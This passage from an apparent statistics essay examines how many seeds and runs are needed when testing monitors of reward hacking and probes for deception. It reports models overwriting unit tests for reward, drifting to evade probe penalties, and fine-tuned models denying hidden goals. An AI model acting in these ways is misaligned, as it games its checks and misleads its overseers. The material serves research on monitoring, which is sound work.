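| 2026, perfect monitor, screening | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |

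Researchers can compare two arms with Fisher's exact test. It holds the total number of hacked runs fixed and calculates how often randomly dividing the runs between the arms would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. In a 2025 experiment, all three unmonitored runs showed hacking and none of the three runs with a probe penalty did. There are 20 ways to assign six runs to two arms of three, and two of them completely separate the hacked runs from the clean ones. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is the lowest possible with three runs per arm.

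Three clean runs are stronger evidence when compared with many unmonitored runs. Compared with ten unmonitored runs that all hacked, they would give *p* = 1/286, or 0.0035. This comparison is valid only if the two sets of runs differ only in the monitor.

Agreement between three seeds is also weak evidence. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used the same LeetCode grading setup to study a stronger check on every answer that passed the weak tests. With one reward for the audited answers, hacking ranged from 1.4% to 21.1% across three seeds, and with another it disappeared in all three. The difference between the two rewards in late attempts to use the loophole had the same sign in every seed, but that would happen one time in four even if the choice of reward made no difference.

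Counting also requires a rule for collapsed and borderline runs. At λ = 10, two of the ten runs in *hacktrace* hacked, one collapsed and seven stayed honest. Comparing seven hacked runs at λ = 0 with two at λ = 10 gives *p* = 0.070. If collapsed runs also count as failures, the comparison is nine against three, and *p* falls to 0.020. One of the two hacked runs at λ = 10 had a gap of only 0.33, while a run with a gap of 0.25 counted as honest. Reclassifying the first as honest makes the comparison seven against one, and *p* is again 0.020. Researchers therefore need to fix the rule before they see the results.

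### A t-test on averages of 30 scores

The 2025 study used a different test for most of its claims of statistical significance. The researchers sampled ten answers from every model to each of 113 test problems. They describe a paired t-test on averages of 30 scores, ten from each of three seeds. The test appears to compare 113 pairs of averages, with one average per problem from each arm.

The standard error then reflects how much the difference between arms varies from problem to problem, because averaging has removed the variation between seeds. Suppose that one of three monitored runs hacks 45% of the time, the other two never hack, and no run in the comparison arm hacks. The mean difference is 15 percentage points. The paired test gives a *t* of about 30 if the hacking run spreads its hacks evenly over the problems, and about 10 if it always hacks on 45% of the problems and never on the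 rest. Either value would count as overwhelming evidence, but the whole difference comes from one run. A test with the run as the unit compares rates of 0.45, 0 and 0 with three zeros, and gives *t* = 1 and *p* = 0.42.

A significant result from the paired test therefore applies only to these particular models. One of the study's surprising findings has this limitation: models trained with a perfect monitor solved more problems than models trained without the loophole (*p* < 0.01). The researchers looked for a cause in the models' behaviour, but chance variation across three seeds could also produce such a gap.

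For another claim, the researchers did use runs as the unit of analysis. They pooled 15 screening runs and 15 penalty runs across five monitors and adjusted for each monitor's accuracy. Screening reduced coding performance by 2.3 points less than penalties did (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). Pooling helped because the claim was about the two methods in general, so runs from every monitor could contribute to the comparison.

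### From three seeds to ten

The follow-up study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), used ten seeds per arm and 400 training steps. Most runs hacked under simple penalties from a probe or a judge. In the 2025 study, no run had hacked under the probe penalty, and none under the judge penalty had ended with a hacking rate above 20%.

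It would be tempting to conclude that three seeds had been misleading and ten revealed the truth. But much else had changed:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per arm | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Probe | Logistic regression on layer 34 | Attention probe on layer 22 |
| Probe's training data | Hacks from the same kind of coding problem | Deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in other settings |
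| Probe's AUROC on coding hacks | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, with examples of this kind of hack | Qwen3 235B, with a general description of reward hacking |
| Collapsed runs | No separate rule | Counted as hacking |

The weaker probe could explain much of the reversal by itself. At the threshold used in training, it flagged only 51% of hacks from this environment. With a penalty of 3 points, a hack earned 3.5 − 0.51 × 3, or about 1.97 on average. Wong and colleagues put the solve rate at about 35% when hacking starts. An honest attempt would then earn 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55, minus about 0.29 for false alarms, or about 1.26. So whatever the seed, hacking earned more on average than an honest attempt, even before the model had learned to avoid detection.

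Another arm of the 2026 study offers a fairer comparison, because the researchers trained the new type of probe on hacks from the coding environment. Its AUROC was 0.98, close to that of the 2025 probe, and its penalty suppressed hacking across the ten seeds. The original finding therefore seems to hold when the probe is about as good as before. The comparison is still inexact because, according to an appendix, these runs used a training set of medium difficulty, and hacking is less common on easier problems.

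The second comparison is screening with a perfect monitor, where the quality of a probe or judge cannot matter. In 2025, this arm had an average hacking rate of 0.9% over three runs, so no run can have exceeded 2.7%. In 2026, hacking broke out in four of ten runs. The monitor removed every hack, but the researchers' definition of a hack excludes answers that overwrite the tests and also solve the problem. Those answers stayed in training with full reward, so the model kept learning to overwrite the tests.

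The extra seeds could explain this change. If 40% of such runs hack, the chance that three runs all stay clean is 0.6³, or about 22%. Longer training could also explain it, because hacks were slowly becoming more common in the 2025 screening runs when those runs ended at step 200. The timing of the four outbreaks would help separate these explanations, since outbreaks before step 200 would point to the seeds and later ones to longer training.

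Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if it collapsed, meaning that its share of correct answers fell below half that of the untrained model, because most collapses seemed to be a way of avoiding the penalty. Only 12 of the project's 670 runs collapsed, but 40% did in the arm with the heaviest penalty, which increased with the probe's score. Whether the monitor looks successful in that arm could therefore depend on this rule.

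### The same seeds and new seeds

Wong and colleagues also tested whether a monitor built from certain runs works equally well on others. They trained the in-domain probe (the one that learned from coding hacks) on answers from the untrained model and from the first three unmonitored runs. They then used it as a penalty in runs with the same three seeds and in runs with seven new ones.

The outcome measured was representation drift, the change in the probe's score for the same text after training. The researchers apply the probe to the untrained and trained models' activations on the same answer, then subtract the untrained model's score from the trained model's. Scores range from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 0.80 on the untrained model and 0.48 on the trained one, the drift is −0.32. Negative drift means the probe has become less likely to flag text it would have flagged before training.

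The probe suppressed hacking on both sets of seeds, and none of the three repeated seeds had an outbreak. But average drift was 0.0 on the repeated seeds (95% interval −0.01 to 0.01) and −0.32 on the seven new ones (−0.36 to −0.27). The drift on the new seeds is similar to the −0.24 that the researchers found with the weaker, out-of-domain probe. The narrow intervals suggest that all seven new runs drifted further than all three repeats. There are 120 ways to choose three runs out of ten, so chance alone would rarely give the repeated seeds the three smallest drifts.

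Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe must match the training seed very closely to prevent evasion completely. The seed mainly set the order of the problems, so the probe had learned from hacks that developed with the problems in the same order. The result is still surprising, because Feng and colleagues found that a rounding difference was enough to make runs with the same seed and data order end far apart, and a penalty alters training much more than rounding does. The evidence comes from one probe and one set of three seeds. Training more probes on other sets of three seeds would show whether the pattern is general.

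Whatever the explanation, the result on new seeds is the relevant one, because teams usually want to monitor future runs. A team that tested this probe only on the seeds that supplied its training data would have reported no drift. That is like testing a classifier on its own training examples.

This experiment also shows that counting hacked runs can fail to reveal a change in the monitor. In another arm, Wong and colleagues used the out-of-domain probe with a very sensitive threshold, and one run fully suppressed hacking while its drift reached about −0.2. When tested on hacks from earlier runs, the probe caught 89% before this training and 48% afterwards. Because this was a single run, it shows that such a loss can happen but not how often. It still suggests measuring drift in every run, including those that appear to show no hacking.

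### Hard problems and easy problems

In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues also compared a hard and an easy set of training problems, with 992 problems in each. Before training, the model solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy one. Without a monitor, the model hacked in all runs on the hard set and in 60% of runs on the easy set. The researchers suggest that a model that often solves the problems gets more reward for honest answers, so hacking has less of an advantage.

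With ten runs per set, the counts are 10 of 10 and 6 of 10. Four of the 20 runs stayed clean, and all four were in the easy group. If difficulty made no difference, the chance that all four would fall in that group is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}} = \frac{210}{4845} \approx 0.043.$$

They could equally have all fallen in the hard group, and counting that possibility too gives a two-sided p-value of 0.087 from Fisher's test. The drop from 100% to 60% is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level. This doesn't show that difficulty has no effect, because Fisher's test is cautious with so few runs.

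The evidence on timing is stronger. Wong and colleagues report that hacking began an average of 70 steps later with the easy problems (*p* < 0.001). Onset times can provide more evidence than a count of how many of the same runs hacked, because they also distinguish a run that starts hacking at step 80 from one that starts at step 300. The researchers also saw the trend in runs with probe and judge penalties, so their test may include more than the 20 unmonitored runs. A run that never hacks has no onset time, and leaving such runs out would understate the delay.

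Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the count was lower only because the four clean runs needed more time to start hacking. Each run's hacking rate stayed nearly the same. This makes it more likely that easy problems prevent some runs from hacking rather than delay it, although the longer runs add no new seeds to the comparison of ten against six.

### When runs resemble one another

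Counting the runs that hack is less useful when hacking develops gradually in all of them. This happened in Wong and colleagues' second task, in which Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies. The reward gave double weight to the amount of detail, and the model learned to invent facts. Without a monitor, the ten runs had an average detail score of 0.96, where 1 means at least 15 checkable claims. The standard error was 0.01, which implies an SD between runs of only about 0.03.

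With an improved judge, which used a more capable model and a lower threshold, the detail score fell to 0.40, also with a standard error of 0.01. These runs also trained on easier biographies. The drop of 0.56 is about 40 standard errors, so three seeds would have been enough to detect it. The share of answers that counted as hacks fell by 86 percentage points.

The improved probe had a much smaller effect, lowering hacking by 9 points compared with no monitor. The detail score was 0.88, against 0.93 for the original probe. Each score has a standard error of 0.03, so the difference of 0.05 is only slightly larger than its own standard error of about 0.04. Even with ten seeds, the results do not show that improving the probe reduced the detail score.

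An earlier abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed that better monitors cut hacking across seeds "from 70-100% to 0%". The November 2026 version claims only that hacking fell to its level before training, and only for some interventions. This narrower claim fits the biography results, where the improved judge stopped the hacking but most of it remained with the improved probe.

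## How much does a probe's AUROC move between seeds?

A probe can be a tool for changing how a model trains, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments, or it can be the result itself. A paper that proposes a new probe often gives its AUROC with a standard deviation over several "seeds". That SD may be 0.003 or 0.20, depending largely on what the researchers repeated. The word covers three different experiments:

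| What the researchers repeat | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the probe | The probe's starting weights and the order of its training batches | The language model, the training examples and the test examples |
| Redrawing the data | The examples that train the probe, and often those that test it | The language model |
| Retraining the model | The language model, and so its activations and often its answers | The training procedure |

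Each SD measures only the variation that the researchers allowed. Refitting a probe ten times on one model shows how stable the fitting is, but the ten AUROCs could be nearly identical and all unusually high because that model happens to be easy to probe.

### Refitting the probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers usually find the weights by logistic regression, which minimises

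$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the vector of activations for example *i*, *y*ᵢ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. No term in the sum curves downward, and the penalty is bowl-shaped, so the total has exactly one lowest point. Training reaches that point from any seed if it runs long enough.

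The penalty is essential when a probe reads thousands of activations and has only a few thousand training examples. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, doubling all the weights would then always reduce the loss, so the loss would have no minimum and the result would depend on when training stopped.

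A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts a layer of hidden units between the activations and the score. Its loss has many low points, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. Gulati and Wunder (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Auditing the Judge*. They had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and then judge their own answers. They recorded the output of each model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words, at the point where the model gives its verdict. They kept the 32 heads that best separated right answers from wrong ones in the training data, and trained an MLP with 128 hidden units to predict whether each answer was correct.

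Gulati and Wunder fitted this probe with five seeds for each model on each of two problem sets. The SD of the AUROC across seeds ranged from 0.003 to 0.014, with the language model, its answers, the selected heads and the test problems held fixed. The seed probably affected more than the starting weights, because training also repeated some examples of the rarer class at random and set aside 15% of the data to decide when to stop. Even two runs with identical settings differed by about 0.002, which Gulati and Wunder traced to how the processor divided its arithmetic among threads. The same kind of rounding effect made Feng and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs diverge, but it has little effect on a small probe.

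These SDs describe single probes, whereas the paper's main results come from averaging the five probes' scores for each answer and computing one AUROC from the averages. This AUROC can be higher than the average of the five probes' own AUROCs. Suppose one probe gives two positives the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two negatives 0.5 and 0.1. A second probe gives the same positives 0.5 and 0.9, and the same negatives 0.1 and 0.6. Each probe ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. But the averaged scores are 0.70 and 0.65 for the positives and 0.30 and 0.35 for the negatives, so the combined AUROC is 1. Real gains are much smaller, but anyone who deploys only one of the five probes should expect a slightly lower AUROC than the published one.

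Averaging also makes the result less dependent on the seed. If the five probes' deviations were independent, the SD would shrink by a factor of roughly √5, from 0.014 to about 0.006. But the probes probably share errors, because they were all trained on the same answers, and in that case the SD would shrink less.

The seed has little effect on most of the paper's comparisons. In five of the six settings, the averaged probe's AUROC was 0.030 to 0.169 higher than that of the model's own verdict (the probability it gave to YES). The smallest of these gains is about twice the largest seed SD. In the other setting, Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school problems, the averaged probe scored 0.015 lower. The seed SD there was 0.014, so a single probe could easily have scored above or below the verdict.

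Differences of a few hundredths are harder to interpret when they come from more elaborate probes. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained probes of about 25 million parameters to find the separate claims in a response and estimate how uncertain the model is about each one. Across five language models, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.908 to 0.944. If each AUROC came from one fit with an SD of 0.014, five equally good probes would span about 0.033 by chance, nearly the whole observed range. Averaging five fits per model would reduce that chance span to about 0.015, which would make the differences between models more convincing.

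A probe with nothing to optimise avoids this source of variation, because the same data always give the same probe. One such probe averages the activations of the positive examples and those of the negative examples separately, then scores a new example by which average it is closer to. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this method came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained linear probe on nine models, after the activations were reduced to a few dimensions chosen to track the labels. With 400 labelled examples on Qwen2-7B, it did slightly better than the trained probe, at 0.907 against 0.894.

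Simple probes can perform worse on other tasks, though. Gulati and Wunder tried 84 combinations of settings, and the MLP beat logistic regression in all of them. With the best settings for each kind of probe, the MLP still led by 0.054 to 0.156. The comparison slightly favours the MLP, which averaged five fits. But the gap is several times the seed SD, so using logistic regression just to remove seed variation would have been a poor choice here.

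### Redrawing the data

A probe also depends on which examples are in its training set. Cho and colleagues tested this on eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, and trained linear probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They divided the questions into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until every part had served as the test set. They kept both answers to a question in the same part, so a probe could not learn about a test question during training.

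They repeated this with three seeds, each giving a different split of the questions. The SD of the AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 for ten of the eleven models. Their probes were penalised logistic regressions, so nearly all of that variation came from the data split rather than the fitting. Some of it is test-set noise, because the test questions also changed with each split.

The paper reports larger spreads with its main results. Three models have spreads of 0.03 or more, and the largest is 0.04, for GPT-2. These can't be SDs over seeds if ten of the eleven models had seed SDs below 0.02. They are probably SDs over the five parts, each of which tests a probe on only about 163 questions. The average of five independent results with an SD of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.04/√5, or 0.018, which would be consistent with seed SDs below 0.02. The five results are not fully independent, because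 their training sets overlap. A reader who took the 0.04 for a seed SD would think the average about twice as unstable as it is.

Neither spread includes variation from the choice of layer. On the model that Cho and colleagues examined most closely, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 at the input to 0.92 at the best layer, so they had to search for a good layer. Choosing the layer with the same data used to measure the AUROC can inflate the result. When they chose the layer again using only training questions, the estimate changed by 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and by 0.026 for GPT-2-Large. The second change is larger than the seed SD of nearly every model.

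Redrawing the data changed the results far more when Cho and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another. The SD in these transfer tests was about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, which they suggest may be due to a mismatch between dataset and model. Geometry gives a more specific explanation for why a small change in a probe can have little effect on the dataset it was trained on but a large effect on another.

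A linear probe is a direction in the space of activations. Suppose positives and negatives form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, and rescale the space so that the clouds are round. Gulati and Wunder prove that the best direction then has an AUROC of Φ(δ/√2), where δ is the distance between the centres in units of the clouds' SD, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below *z*. Their argument extends easily to a probe that points elsewhere. If *c* is the cosine of the angle between the probe and the best direction, the probe sees only the fraction *c* of the distance, so

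$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. If the best possible AUROC is 0.99, the formula gives these values:

| Cosine between the probe and the best direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.990 |
| 0.99 | 0.989 |
| 0.90 | 0.982 |
| 0.50 | 0.878 |
| 0.10 | 0.592 |
| 0.00 | 0.500 |
| −0.10 | 0.408 |

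Near the top of the table, changing the cosine by 0.1 lowers the AUROC by 0.008. Near a cosine of zero, the same change in cosine changes the AUROC by 0.092, more than ten times as much, and can make a slightly useful probe rank examples the wrong way round. A new draw of training questions may therefore hardly affect the AUROC on the original dataset but change it a lot on a dataset where the probe points in nearly the wrong direction.

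Cho and colleagues found directions like that. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of invented facts, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.08 in absolute value. The formula is only a rough guide here, because real clouds are not round and rescaling them changes the angles. For a cosine of −0.08 it gives 0.43, well above the lowest observed score of 0.18. Even so, a seed SD measured on familiar data should not be applied to unfamiliar data.

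Training on several datasets together may help, because the probe must then use a direction that works for all of them. For Mistral-7B, this raised the average transfer AUROC from 0.394 to 0.806, but these averages don't show whether the SD also fell.

Redrawing the training sample should matter less when the sample is larger. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. The conversations came from 28 families, such as deception games and false reports about tool use. They trained probes on samples of different sizes, then tested whether the probes could detect an agent secretly pursuing a side task in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces. For each sample size below the maximum, they drew ten random samples and averaged the results.

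Each of the ten redraws by Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the probe different rows from the same 28 families. One part of the paper calls these redraws "orderings", but they changed more than the order of the training batches. With 3,000 rows, or only about 107 per family, the results varied widely between redraws.

The result for the full training set of 152,980 rows comes from one probe, because no different sample could be drawn. The error bars for the smaller samples reflect the choice of both training rows and test episodes. At full size the bar reflects only the choice of test episodes, so it can shrink even if the probe is no more stable. The best probe reached 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. If refitting had an SD of 0.003, as in Gulati and Wunder's steadiest setting, that lead would be over three SDs. With the SD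 from their least steady setting, it would be less than one. SDs tend to shrink as the AUROC nears 1, so the true SD is probably towards the lower end of this range, but a few refits on the full data would settle it.

When a probe learns from a model's own answers, regenerating those answers is another source of variation, even without random sampling. Gulati and Wunder used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, but only about 47% of the output was byte-for-byte identical in a second run. A changed answer has different activations and may have a different label. Their seed SDs of 0.003 to 0.014 don't include this variation because they generated the answers only once. They say a complete estimate would require repeating the whole process from generation onwards.

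### Retraining the monitored model

Refitting and redrawing both leave the language model unchanged. To claim that a kind of probe can read models trained in a certain way, researchers need several models trained that way, each with its own seed. They can apply the old probe to each new model, which tests whether a monitor still works after the model has changed. Or they can fit a new probe to each model, which tests whether the property is readable at all. The two tests can give different results, because an old probe can fail on a model that a new probe reads well.

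AUROC can also stay the same after a change that would disable a monitor. It depends only on how the examples rank, so it doesn't change if retraining lowers every score by 0.3. But a monitor that raises an alarm at 0.5 would then miss everything that used to score between 0.5 and 0.8. Wong and colleagues measured a drop of 0.32 when they tested their probe on new training seeds, and that drop could have left the AUROC unchanged. Anyone who reuses a probe should report its alarm rate at the original threshold as well as its AUROC.

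Retraining can change the labels too. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, report AUROCs for a model's judgement of whether it can answer a factual question correctly. No probe is involved. They ask the model directly and compute the score from its probabilities for "yes" and "no":

$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

A question counts as positive if the model answers it correctly. Two copies of a model trained with different seeds may know different facts, so the same question can be positive for one copy and negative for the other. The AUROC then varies because both the scores and the set of positives change. The same happens with a reward-hacking probe if each copy is tested on its own answers.

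Fu and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning with different seeds in two settings. The AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.635 over three runs in one setting, and from 0.770 to 0.790 over four runs in the other. If AUROC is normally distributed across seeds, these ranges suggest an SD of about 0.01 in both settings, although so few runs give only a rough estimate. This SD is no larger than the effect of refitting an MLP in Gulati and Wunder's study.

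It would be risky to assume the same for reinforcement learning, because disclosure rates differed widely between Feng and colleagues' runs. Fu and colleagues also have a reinforcement learning stage with several seeds, but those runs all start from one fine-tuned model, so they leave out any variation from the earlier stages.

Another experiment by Fu and colleagues shows the difference between keeping an old readout and fitting a new one. They taught models new facts and measured the judgement again, first without any further training and then after training the judgement on the updated model:

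| Model | Before the update | After learning new facts | After training the judgement as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |

The 3B model answered 51% of questions correctly after the update, up from 39%, but its judgement of what it knew fell almost to chance. Training that judgement restored it, though some of the recovery would have happened without new facts, since the same training raised the original 3B model to 0.777. The fall of 0.220 is more than twenty times the SD of about 0.01 between seeds, so small variation between seeds of one procedure doesn't show that a readout will still work under a different procedure.

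Existing results for probes are similar. Cho and colleagues applied a probe trained on GPT-2 to the larger GPT-2-Medium, where it scored 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium under the same protocol. A probe transferred from GPT-2-Medium to GPT-2 scored 0.50. These two models differ in size and started from different random weights. Copies made by reinforcement learning usually start from identical weights, so their activations should stay much more alike and an existing probe should transfer better.

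Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to testing many retrained copies. They fitted a separate probe to each of eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each of which pursued a hidden goal and denied it when asked. The AUROC for telling false denials from honest ones was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five versions, 0.83 and 0.81 for two others, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. The researchers suspected that the lowest-scoring model did not really believe it had the goal in that context. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the prompt, its AUROC rose to 0.93. Each version had a different goal, so the spread can't be attributed to the seed. Training several models for each goal would show how much of the spread comes from the goal and how much from the training run.

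Very few studies seem to have trained several copies of one model by reinforcement learning, changing only the seed, and reported a probe's AUROC on each copy. Gulati and Wunder and Cho and colleagues both probed publicly released models, each of which exists in only one copy. Wong and colleagues had ten independently trained copies, but they compared old and new seeds by drift rather than AUROC. There is therefore no reliable figure for the SD of AUROC across such copies, which is the SD that matters most to someone who monitors reinforcement learning.

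This gap can't be filled by more refits. Suppose refitting has an SD of 0.01 and retraining one of 0.03. Ten probes on a single model give an average AUROC with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.03^2 + \frac{0.01^2}{10}} \approx 0.030$$

as an estimate for the training procedure. One probe on each of three models gives √((0.03² + 0.01²)/3), or 0.018. The ten refits would look far more convincing in a paper, because their visible SD is only 0.01, yet they provide much less information about the next model. They are also much cheaper, which may explain why they are so common. Picking the best refit instead of averaging them, say the best of 100 probe seeds, would add a bias on top.

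### What repeated seeds cannot reveal

A probe can give the same AUROC for every seed and still detect the wrong thing. Suppose a researcher collects lies by adding "answer dishonestly" to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, and collects honest answers without it. A probe can reach an AUROC of 1.00 by detecting the added instruction. It will score the same with every seed, redraw and retrained model, so the SD will be zero. Repeating the runs cannot expose the problem because the instruction is present in all of them, but removing it from the test prompts may lower the AUROC to 0.50.

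Real shortcuts are usually less complete. Gulati and Wunder looked for one by training a detector on seven surface features of each answer, including its length, its number of digits and the size of the final number. This detector reached 0.78 to 0.80 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the full probe reached 0.87 to 0.91, so much of the probe's performance was possible without using the model's activations.

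They then removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from those seven features. The AUROC fell by only 0.012 to 0.035, so the probe did not depend heavily on those features. It could still depend on nonlinear cues or on cues that nobody measured, because this procedure would not remove them.

The probes' AUROC was similar across five seeds but fell when the training and test problems came from different datasets. Gulati and Wunder trained probes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and tested them on MATH, then did the reverse. Compared with a probe trained on the target problems, the AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.040 to 0.270. The largest fall, from 0.865 to 0.595 for Llama 3.1 8B, is 19 times the largest seed SD. The models' numerical precision and the maximum answer length also changed between datasets, so the type of problem may not be the only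 cause. The probes that ignored surface features did even worse when moved from GSM8K to MATH, losing 0.249 to 0.405. Correcting for surface features apparently made the probes more dependent on the dataset, though this comparison does not prove the cause.

Changing a few words in the prompt can have as large an effect. Hollinsworth and colleagues read their probes after adding a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to the conversation, and tried three versions on the same SHADE-Arena transcripts. For Qwen3.5-2B, the AUROC of a single probe design varied by up to 0.33 between versions. For models in that family with at least 9 billion parameters, it varied by no more than 0.06, which is still several times a typical SD from refitting. If a paper uses one wording throughout, repeated seeds will not show any of this variation.

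The system prompt had a similarly large effect on one of the models with a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only if the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. With that prompt, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. With the same weights and probe but a prompt describing a free-tier user, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials. The researchers argue that the model behaves like a different character for free-tier users, one that may not believe it has the goal, in which case the denial isn't a lie. That is plausible, since they trained it to stay close to the original model for those users, but no independent measurement of belief confirms it. An auditor who tested only the free-tier prompt would have missed the goal, even with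 more seeds.

A stronger check for leaks is to hold the text constant and vary the truth. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that both denied having a particular goal. Only one had the goal, so the same denial was a lie from one model and honest from the other. They removed the models' reasoning from the transcripts so that it couldn't reveal which model was lying. A monitor that reads only the text could do no better than an AUROC of 0.5 here, but the probe reached 0.995.

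This rules out a textual cue but not a cue in the weights, because all the lies came from one fine-tuned model and all the honest denials from another. The probe was trained on general falsehoods, not trained to distinguish the two models, but separately trained models can differ in many ways, and an accidental difference might push their scores apart. The comparison has only one training run per label, however many denials each model produced. Training several models with the goal and several without it, each from its own seed, would make it much less likely that an accidental difference coincides with which denials are lies.

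## What do a mean and a standard deviation over a few runs tell?

Papers that repeat training usually report the mean and standard deviation over three to five runs. With so few runs, both are rough estimates.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) lists the individual runs behind some of its averages, so readers can check what five runs support. Sahu and Pandey trained Holo3-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model that operates a computer from screenshots by choosing what to click or type. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the model never turned on the filter for remote jobs because it wrongly assumed the filter was already on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the correct click, and Sahu and Pandey trained the model using GRPO combined with imitation of that correction. They showed each trained model 21 screenshots from new attempts at the task and counted how often it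 made the correct click.

### Five runs of one procedure

The five runs made the click at rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, for a mean of 0.53. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.605. Sahu and Pandey report an SD of 0.35, which equals √(0.605/5), so they seem to have divided by *n*. Dividing by *n* − 1 gives √(0.605/4), or 0.39. Their SD for the five runs of a second task also matches division by *n*.

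The standard error is 0.39/√5, or 0.174. The multiplier for five runs is 2.78, so the 95% interval for the procedure's mean is

$$0.534 \pm 2.78 \times 0.174, \quad \text{or about } 0.05 \text{ to } 1.02.$$

The upper limit is impossible, since no rate can exceed 1. The formula assumes that results are roughly bell-shaped, and these five results are not. The lower limit is about the rate of the untrained model, which made the click on 5% of the screenshots. By this interval, five runs are barely enough to show that the training helps on average, even though three of them ended above 0.75.

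Sahu and Pandey print a much narrower interval, from 0.44 to 0.63. They pooled the 105 results (21 screenshots for each of five models) and resampled them as if they were independent. The textbook formula for 105 independent trials gives the same limits:

$$0.534 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.534 \times 0.466}{105}}.$$

This is pseudoreplication again, and none of the five runs falls inside the interval.

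### Two claims that replication overturned

An earlier draft of the same paper reported that the Indeed click failed in all 14 tests across four attempts at training, and concluded that changing the weights could not teach it. When Sahu and Pandey repeated the training with five seeds, the success rates ranged from 0.00 to 0.86. The original failure looks like a draw from the low end of that range, and they withdrew the claim.

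They also withdrew a learning curve. With one seed, a model's success rate at typing a required text rose from 0.47 to 0.82 as training examples increased from 4 to 16. Averages over three draws of the data were 0.44, 0.25 and 0.40, with SDs of 0.15 to 0.24, so the steady rise disappeared. With SDs that large, three draws are too few to rule out that more examples help.

To test whether several runs really predict better than one, Sahu and Pandey split the runs for each task into two halves and used one half to predict the average of the other. The mean of a half was 1.3 to 1.7 times as accurate as a single run. That is roughly what averaging independent noise should achieve. If each half has *m* runs, the ratio of the typical errors is

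$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/m}{\sigma^2/m + \sigma^2/m}} = \sqrt{\frac{m+1}{2}},$$

which is 1.2 for halves of two runs and 1.7 for halves of five. The improvement looks modest because the half being predicted is noisy too. Measured against the true mean, an average of five runs is √5, or 2.2, times as accurate as one run. Single runs could be badly off: on two of the tasks, a tenth of them missed the average by at least 0.34.

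Errors of that size can reverse a comparison. One published gain for computer-using agents is 7.7 percentage points on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Sahu and Pandey calculate that if single runs had an SD of about 0.3, comparing one run per arm would give a true gain of this size the wrong sign in 33% to 44% of cases. Assuming a normal distribution, the figure is 43% with one run per arm and still 34% with five. The SD of 0.3 comes from their own tasks, so the calculation doesn't show that the published gain is false.

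Sahu and Pandey also trained 24 models on the Indeed task to measure where the variation came from, using three separately collected sets of training data and eight seeds. The choice of data accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. Most of the rest was a residual, which they attribute to nondeterminism between runs. But they seem to have trained only one model for each combination of data and seed, so the residual also contains any seed effect that differs between datasets. The 10% therefore shows only that no seed did much better than the others on all three datasets, and runs with different seeds on one dataset could still disagree.

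When the runs used subsamples of a single batch of data instead of separately collected batches, the SD on this task halved, from 0.36 to 0.18. None of those 24 runs fell below a rate of 0.10, compared with three of the ten runs on separately collected data, so subsampling alone would have missed these failures.

### The SD is uncertain too

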